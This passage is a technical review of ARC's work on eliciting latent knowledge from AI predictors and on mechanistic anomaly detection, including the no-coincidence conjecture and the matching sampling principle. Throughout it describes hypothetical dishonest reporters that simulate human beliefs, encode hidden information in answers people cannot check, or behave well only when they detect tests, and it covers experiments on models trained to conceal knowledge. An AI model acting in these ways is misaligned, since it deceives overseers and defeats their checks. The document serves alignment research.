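To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and anyone who observes a few of the variables can use it to calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, giving what is there, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

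The *direct translator* searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The *human simulator* takes only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. The two agree whenever the video tells the whole story:

| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
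| Training: a thief carries it off in full view | No | No |
| Later: a thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator get the same score on the first two cases, so training on those cases can't separate them. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples, a good enough simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator reproduces only 9,900.

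Armstrong and Mindermann had found the same kind of ambiguity in human behaviour, which fits many different goals equally well. In eliciting latent knowledge, developers have the advantage of being able to look inside the network, so a training strategy can reward or penalize how a reporter arrives at its answers as well as the answers themselves.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues evaluate strategies through a game between a builder and a breaker:

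1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or implausible, or that the strategy would produce the honest reporter after all.

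If the breaker's story survives, the strategy has failed, however unlikely the story is. A solution therefore has the form

there is a strategy S such that, for every plausible world W, training with S in W produces an honest reporter.

A single world in which S fails is enough to refute it, but proving that S works would require an argument that covers every world.

To win, the breaker must show that the network understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A theft that the predictor fails to foresee is not a counterexample, because there is no knowledge to elicit.

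The standard is this demanding because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. It also lets researchers test a strategy on paper, which takes much less time than training a model. One might object that no real network reasons with a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that it would be strange for a method to work on messy real predictors and fail on this simple one. That reply is fair for any single counterexample, but it is less convincing when the breaker combines several extreme assumptions that are each plausible alone.

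### Strategies and the worlds that defeat them

Several of the builder's strategies try to improve the answers used to train the reporter. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tampers with it on purpose, and labels the cases herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and she exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will think the diamond is safe, so a reporter that imitates the observer will disagree with the trusted person's label. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes the best possible inferences within people's understanding of the world, so it checks all hundred flaws. It matches her labels but still misses an attack that depends on physics people don't know.

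The builder can then try to extend what people know by training AI assistants to run experiments and explain the results. Debate is one way to keep them honest. But training may discover a pattern with much less computation than it takes to explain it. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before any network could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ELK allows only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so people's understanding may never catch up with the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues therefore believe that debate would leave the problem unsolved even if all its other difficulties were overcome. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

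The builder's other strategies penalize some feature that the human simulator is likely to have. A penalty on complexity seems promising because the simulator must contain a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts. If the model of human reasoning takes a billion bits to describe and the definitions take ten million, the penalty selects the translator. However, the predictor can keep growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, and defining "diamond" in terms of fields takes two billion bits, the same penalty selects the simulator.

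A penalty on *computation time* is meant to favor the translator because the simulator has to work out a whole scene from the video for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor has perhaps 10^13 variables, so looking things up is slow, while inference in the human's net is fairly easy. This counterexample is weaker than the one against the complexity penalty, because some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message. But an encrypted message would probably be unreadable to the translator too, and so give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever set of training questions could be hard for the simulator alone.

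Another penalty counts the reporter's own computation plus all the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor produces the video last, so a reporter that needs the video depends on everything before it. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon and hides the theft with a screen that tears at one o'clock. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has calculated events up to noon, while the simulator needs the later calculation to determine whether people will see the torn screen.

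The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it over honesty.

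A human simulator uses only the video, so it would work with many different predictors, whereas a translator works with only one. The builder can therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor. If it is, it simulates a human, and if not, it gives nonsense answers. The check can be simple if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation might, since a few laws govern an enormous number of atoms.

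Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. One proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many similar situations and penalize inconsistencies. Christiano and colleagues argue that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent, but say that this argument is "very far from watertight". In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

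### How formal the problem is

An appendix to the report states the problem in general terms. Someone starts with a network, a loss function that scores its errors, and a training method. To solve ELK, they must supply a modified network that can also answer a question Q in ordinary language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new network must

- run in about the same time as the original,
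- have about the same loss when nobody asks it a question, and
- never give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

People can measure running time and loss once they agree on what "about the same" means. But the condition on answers depends on the word "knows", and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it. They don't expect one before somebody solves the problem, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

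Christiano and colleagues list signs that a network knows the answer to a question. The question should be about something definite in the world that has observable effects, such as the location of the diamond. The network should understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its calculations should track the diamond's location, and this should lower its loss. Its prediction in the case at hand should be a good one only if A′ is true. They consider these signs together compelling evidence that the network knows, but say they can't test for them in an arbitrary case.

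*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, whose right answer would be "unambiguous" to someone who understood the situation. Suppose an AI that thinks in terms of physical fields is asked whether a chair is the same one that was there a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the answer should be "yes", even though the AI may have no concept of a lasting object. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, it would be clearly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. By contrast, it may be unclear whether something that an AI assembles atom by atom counts as a strawberry, but the object clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant, and a solution to ELK should reveal that.

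Christiano and colleagues think that answers to such plain questions could be enough to guide a powerful AI. A person could ask about possible versions of herself tomorrow, check that each has been fed and is really who she appears to be, and choose the one she would most trust to decide next. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one would judge the AI's plans. This proposal descends from Christiano's 2012 formula, but uses predicted future people instead of a deliberator in an imaginary room. The people in the chain have to choose well, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people also have to do this without AI.

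ELK is less well defined than Hilbert's decision problem was in 1928, because nobody could immediately recognize a solution. A proposed solution would be a training strategy for which nobody had yet found a counterexample. To judge it, the researchers who know the problem best would have to decide which worlds were plausible and what a network knew in each of them.

A special case of ELK can be stated entirely in mathematics. Given two Bayes nets and the correct translation between them, the problem is to determine whether a particular training method always finds that translation. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching up the two nets *ontology identification*. They were unsure whether it made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5 per cent, because real predictors may also learn to pursue goals or to run learning processes of their own. The special case also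 takes the correct translation as given, although this is the hardest part to define.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, list the features of every counterexample up to then. For example, the predictor's net might be arbitrarily large, or it might have a shorter description than the human's net. A strategy could win $5,000 without solving the problem if the breaker would have to add something new to that list to defeat it. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and especially promising. It awarded prizes at its own discretion and warned that the rules of the game weren't fully precise.

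The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 in prizes. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was on ARC's board. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000. This included 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

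ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the entries into families, each with a counterexample. Four of them show the range:

| Strategy | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe | The reporter picks at random among the stories that fit the video |
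| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | Honest answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is on the dark side of the Moon |
| Penalize large changes in the answers when the world changes only slightly | As a thief raises his screen faster and faster, a simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where the small change of adding "not" reverses the meaning |
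| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update each time | The predictor begins to use a completely new way of modelling the world, and simulating people is the simplest way to cover it |

*ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, presents one of the prize-winning designs that make the reporter useful to another AI. It makes the predictor rely on the reporter's output, so that everything the predictor uses has to pass through human concepts. A human simulator would lose more of the predictor's information than a direct translator would. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that keeps the information by encoding it in details that people can't verify.

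ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the contest entries, but found that most explored ideas it had already considered. It had underestimated how often people would arrive at the same ideas independently. This overlap is some evidence that people working independently can understand the problem in the same way without a formal statement. ARC also acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Its researchers later worked on a more mathematical question, how to formalize the presumption that quantities are independent, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK.

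### Experiments on what models know

Experimenters have tried to find knowledge inside existing language models with *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activations and output a score. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any correct answers at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

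[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts each group's average activation from the activations in that group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".

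Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers was right 83.7 per cent of the time. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. With the same misleading questions, CCS applied to UnifiedQA was 83.8 per cent accurate, slightly more than without them.

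However, the formula doesn't refer to truth. When the probabilities add up to 1, a probe that reverses every answer satisfies it equally well, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. A human simulator can also pass the consistency test, because a person with a definite opinion believes either a statement or its negation, but not both. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS relies on truth being the most prominent difference left after the subtraction. Farquhar and colleagues had shown in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the probe may find something else, such as whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt.

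In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that have learned the right answers but sometimes don't give them. They trained 96 models, eight on each of twelve datasets, to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should reject 21 + 34 = 55 and accept 21 + 34 = 65. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", which resembles the step from simple cases in the vault to ones that people can't judge.

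"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" measures success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On Bob's hard questions, a probe that had learned his mistakes scored 0.53 on average, while one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe closed 75 per cent of the gap between these scores, reaching about 0.79. It closed 89 per cent when it didn't have to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. CCS did worse, closing 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy examples and 15 per cent when trained on all the examples without labels.

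These results show that a model can represent the truth in much the same way whether or not it reports it. But Mallen and colleagues had trained each model on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and "Bob" made simple mistakes that no one would confuse with the beliefs of a well-informed person. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a different test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. Their most effective method did not need access to the activations. An auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret.

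The newest broad test is much less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier datasets were too easy, because truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer. They tested methods such as CCS and probes trained on easy questions with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, changing one of these conditions at a time:

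| Challenge | What happened |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| The prompt asks whether a political statement is true | Nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth |
| At least 99 per cent of the training examples are safe computer commands, and the probe must detect malicious ones | Only a probe trained on separate easy questions exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller |
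| Maths solutions are mixed with political opinions that have no correct answer | Every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

Irrelevant features lowered accuracy less when they were less noticeable. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues also combined many probes, and combined CCS with training on easy questions. These combinations sometimes helped, but no method did well on all the challenges.

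Other recent work trains the model instead of reading it from outside. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how good their human oversight was, then asks the deployed model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. ARC considered a very similar idea in its contest and objected that, if the training data come from evaluators of quality 1 to N, a model may learn how the label relates to the data and then behave badly when given a quality label that no evaluator had. The model could also learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than N who still misses some kinds of tampering.

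### Why a high score doesn't settle the worst case

An experimenter can score a probe only against answers that some person was able to write, so a reporter that simulated that person would get a perfect score. Mallen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing probes on hard questions that the probes never saw in training but whose answers the experimenters know. Their test can expose a probe that imitates someone who can answer only easy questions, but not one that would imitate the experimenters themselves. This limitation matters because people will most need a reporter when even the experimenters don't know the answer.

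The test questions also concern concepts that people and models share, such as sums, news topics and whether a review is positive. The breaker's worlds are hard because the predictor's concepts have no short translation into human ones. A probe could therefore recover every arithmetic fact in a model and still fail on a network that predicts events using concepts people have no words for.

High scores do bear on how likely the breaker's worlds are. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers expect honest answers on easy questions to generalize to hard ones without special effort. If probes keep finding the truth as models become more capable, that expectation will look more reasonable and the worst case will matter less. Failures are stronger evidence, provided the model had the knowledge, because a method that confuses truth with political leaning in an ordinary model already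 has a real counterexample.

Without known correct answers to check against, a broken method can look the same as a working one. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these techniques to detect an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test the method on such cases, and it might fail without any sign until the damage was done.

### The four tests

ELK specifies the network, its loss and the limit on computation exactly, but "knows", "unambiguous" and "plausible" depend on judgement. Christiano and colleagues chose cases where almost everyone would agree. This works well for the stolen diamond, but would work less well for a strategy that failed only in borderline cases.

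Counterexamples are easier to check than solutions. Someone who expects no danger from AI can still follow the story of the careful thief and see why the penalty favours a dishonest reporter. A solution would be a strategy that survived every attempt to find a counterexample, and people could reasonably disagree about whether those attempts had been thorough enough. ARC set the problem, judged the entries and supplied the counterexamples, so the contest doesn't show that independent referees would reach the same verdicts.

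The problem statement rules out most trivial solutions. A reporter that always answers "I don't know" fails because the network has latent knowledge of a better answer. A predictor too weak to have any latent knowledge has a high loss, and having a team of people study every plan for years would exceed the limit on computation. The only trivial solution left is the human simulator, and the difficulty of ELK is excluding it.

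Developers can already train probes on the networks they build, so they can test some ELK strategies experimentally. Canavan and colleagues' results give developers a reason not to rely on current probes without labelled examples from the task at hand. None of these experiments has yet involved a network with important knowledge that its testers lack.

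## The no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle

Developers might detect a deceptive network without getting honest answers from it if they knew why it behaves well in training and could tell when that reason no longer applies. ARC's researchers turned to this idea after their report on eliciting latent knowledge. The idea requires a definition of "explanation" that a computer can use, and the search for one has led to two statements that resemble mathematical conjectures more than most alignment work does.

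### The usual reason

Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. In training, the predictor predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the predicted video is the same but the reason for it is different. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would explain why the predictor usually predicts a diamond on camera, then flag any new case in which it does so for a different reason. Developers would not have to translate the network's concepts into human ones. Filan (2023), who interviewed the ARC researcher Mark Xu about the idea, describes the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

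The idea depends on what counts as a reason. Proofs are too demanding, because nobody can prove much about a large network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked instead at how mathematicians make good guesses about things they can't prove. When they know the probabilities of two events and nothing about how the events are related, they multiply:

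P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B).

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so this rule predicts about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and infinitely many overall. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but most mathematicians believe it.

Such a guess is open to revision. The same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but we drop that prediction once we notice that one number in each pair must be even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Sometimes a correction reverses the prediction. The rule gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none.

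Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof to reach a conclusion, it always gives an answer and revises it as arguments come in. For example, suppose a small circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Treating the two conditions as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. Given the argument that x₂ appears in both conditions, the estimator should revise this to 1/8, which is correct.

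The paper lists six properties a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of X + Y should equal its estimate of X plus its estimate of Y, it should accept proofs as arguments, and irrelevant or repeated arguments shouldn't change its answer. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and two of the properties were informal, because "irrelevant" and "no reason to think X and Y are related" have no definition. They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. For example, if A, B and C are each +1 or −1, a proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1, which makes the estimate worse if B and C are both −1.

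### The conjecture

An estimator can explain a network's behaviour only if an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman formalised this principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

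The statement concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every logic gate turns different inputs into different outputs. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore shuffles the strings of 3n bits without merging any of them. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, there is a verifier V, a program that takes a circuit C and a string π and runs in polynomial time, such that

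- for every C that has P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1, and
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The string π plays the part of an explanation, and V checks it.

With n = 10, a circuit shuffles 30-bit strings, of which 2^20 = 1,048,576 end in ten zeros. If the shuffle were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would be expected to do so. The chance that none would is about e^(−1,024), which is less than one in 10^444.

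A circuit that flips every bit has P, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, and π only has to contain this explanation. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has some structure that can be described to the verifier in a short string.

This doesn't hold for circuits as small as n = 10, where some will have P by luck. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates. For n = 10, there are roughly e^18,000 ways to build one, and each has P by luck with a probability of about e^(−1,024). As n increases, that probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, there are at most about e^160,000 circuits, and each has P by luck with a probability of about e^(−1,048,576), so probably none do.

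Unlike a proof checker, the verifier may make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and shuffles the other 2n bits with no discernible pattern. Only one hit is then expected on those 2n bits, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e (37 per cent). V must accept every such circuit that has P, but the only structure π can describe is the untouched bits. V will therefore presumably also accept similar circuits that don't have P. The second condition allows this because such circuits are rare.

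### Discarded versions

ARC discarded two earlier versions of the conjecture. In one, circuits took n bits and output a single bit, and the surprising property was always outputting 1. A verifier could run the circuit on a few hundred random inputs and accept if it output 1 every time. It would accept every circuit with the property and reject any that behaved like a coin toss, without needing an explanation.

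That version also used an unsuitable definition of a random circuit. Under some natural ways of generating random circuits, most circuits give the same output for every input. If more than 1 per cent always output 1, no verifier can accept all of them and reject 99 per cent of random circuits, so the conjecture would be false for an uninteresting reason.

The next version used circuits that turned 2n bits into n bits, and the surprising property was never outputting all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because with n = 100 a typical circuit would output all zeros on only one input in 2^100, too few for a verifier to find. But these circuits still didn't behave like random functions, so ARC chose reversible circuits, because computer scientists conjecture that deep random ones are practically indistinguishable from random shuffles. Neyman says a clever use of sampling might trivialize the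 current version too, in which case ARC would revise it.

### How hard the conjecture would be to settle

Most complexity theorists believe that NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs, differs from coNP, the class whose "no" answers have them. The no-coincidence conjecture is a weakened form of the claim that the two classes are the same.

The link comes from the difficulty of deciding whether a circuit has P. Given any ordinary circuit D that turns n bits into one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0, and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when D never outputs 1 (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round). Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, so deciding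 whether it never does is as hard as any problem in coNP. If a verifier accepted every circuit with P and no others, NP would equal coNP. The conjecture allows the verifier some mistakes, so it could be true even if the classes differ.

If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true because very few random circuits have the property P. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science.

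The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so it could not be proved from them. Its researchers expect that no proof could rule out that some circuit has P by luck, however implausible that is. They still think it is realistic to find a particular verifier that would very likely work.

The 99 per cent figure matters less than it seems, if one accepts a further assumption. A circuit is a mistake if V accepts it with some π although it lacks P. The accepted π and an input that produces a hit form a short certificate that the circuit is a mistake. A standard translation therefore turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a mistake. A stricter verifier would require an explanation for both C and f(C). Circuits with P still pass, because they aren't mistakes, so f(C) also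 has P. A mistake passes only if V also wrongly accepts f(C).

If each round catches at least a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 44 rounds reduce a mistake rate of 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But each translation may make the circuit much larger, so the explanations can quickly become enormous. The translation may also preserve whatever caused V's mistake, in which case further rounds catch nothing.

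### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to replace circuits with neural networks. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions. Whether a network does so depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input.

The common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When two unrelated inputs pass through a wide random ReLU layer, their outputs have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, and after many layers the correlation approaches 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. With tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric around zero, the correlation shrinks towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson proved, using an approximation for wide networks,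 that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero, so the shifted function meets this condition.

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has property P if none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The verifier must meet the same conditions as before. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they explain that if it is, rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, and if it is false, inscrutable networks may be common.

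As printed, the conjecture seems to need a repair. If the outputs are nearly independent, each of the 2^n inputs has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving all negative numbers, so a random network would have about one such input on average. About 37 per cent of random networks would have none, and no verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Requiring that the first n/2 outputs never be all negative would make networks that satisfy the condition rare, as intended. With n = 20, a random network would then have an average of about 1,024 inputs that violate the condition.

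### Competing with random sampling

The conjecture is about whether explanations exist and doesn't specify how useful they must be. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts a measure of usefulness based on random sampling. The simplest way to estimate a network's average behavior is to run it on many random inputs, so a good explanation should let a program estimate that behavior at least as accurately in the same time.

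Let M be an architecture with parameters θ, so that M_θ(c, x) is the number the network outputs for a context c and an input x, both strings of random bits. According to the *matching sampling principle*, for every architecture there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with the following properties for every tolerance ε > 0:

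1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match the compute and expected squared error of running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point.

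ARC's first attempt left out the context c, which allowed a trivial solution in which π contained the network's average output and G copied it. With a context, the network has a different average output for each value of c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 averages, too many for π to list. G only has to be accurate on average over c, because a particular c might encode an elaborate program that π was not written to explain.

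Sampling works on every network, whatever its structure, so one might doubt that any other method can always match it. ARC replies that a network can depart from a simple estimate either through structure or by chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where the simple estimate is 50 per cent. The gap may come from structure, such as gates that share inputs, which π can describe. Alternatively, only the first ten input bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case π can specify that only those ten bits matter, and G can check all 1,024 combinations. If G has time to check only 512, it assumes that half of the rest output 1, which gives about a quarter of the squared error of 512 random samples.

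When the remaining detail is effectively random, a mechanistic estimate can't do much better than sampling. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but hopes that an estimator that always does so will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Finding the explanation

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which represents the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, into parameters θ. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π and takes at most a constant factor more time than T. The error in condition 2 is then averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a model took as long as training it, developers would pay twice as much for a model they could explain.

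E may need access to the training run. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a plan could be hidden in a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would find it. But a program with access to the training run could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

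### The undefined word

The first two conditions have exact definitions, but the third, "mechanistic", doesn't. Without it, the principle would be true but useless, because a program that takes random samples meets the first two conditions without explaining anything.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an informal rule that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives its author's own views rather than the organization's, illustrates this with an example from number theory. Someone checks 1,000 of the numbers up to 2^30 to estimate what share have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of them do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 per cent, because it has no reason to expect an imbalance, and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked,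 which gives about 50.000002 per cent. If the true share were 52 per cent, there should be a reason, and the estimator would change its answer only when given that reason.

This caution makes sense for a model that might be deceptive, though it looks perverse in number theory. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass any number of tests, so an estimator based on sampling will predict that it always behaves well. A mechanistic estimator gives those tests almost no weight when predicting the model's behavior on untested inputs.

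A rule of thumb is to forbid random sampling, but ARC acknowledges that this isn't quite right. An estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others. The rule also has to apply to every part of the calculation, since a program could build a complicated object from the weights and sample that. *Low probability estimation*, a page about a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. It can't yet serve as one, because the principle itself uses the word "mechanistic", which it is supposed to define.

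### Results on random networks

ARC has met its own standard in some cases where the network or problem is random and no explanation is needed. One of the earliest cases was estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k randomly chosen directions.

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network. The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks *cumulants*, statistics such as the mean, the variance and the correlations among groups of neurons. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous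 layer. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output under the ReLU activation function as about 0.4.

For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor that grows with n, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm had a lower error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations.

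The algorithm did even better on rare events. A thousand samples give almost no information about an event that happens once in 100,000 cases. Using about as many operations as drawing N samples would take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. This ability matters most for safety, because catastrophes should be rare.

These results have several limits:

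- The algorithm's cost grows faster with depth than sampling's does, and no method yet matches sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.
- The code often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers didn't optimize it for real hardware.
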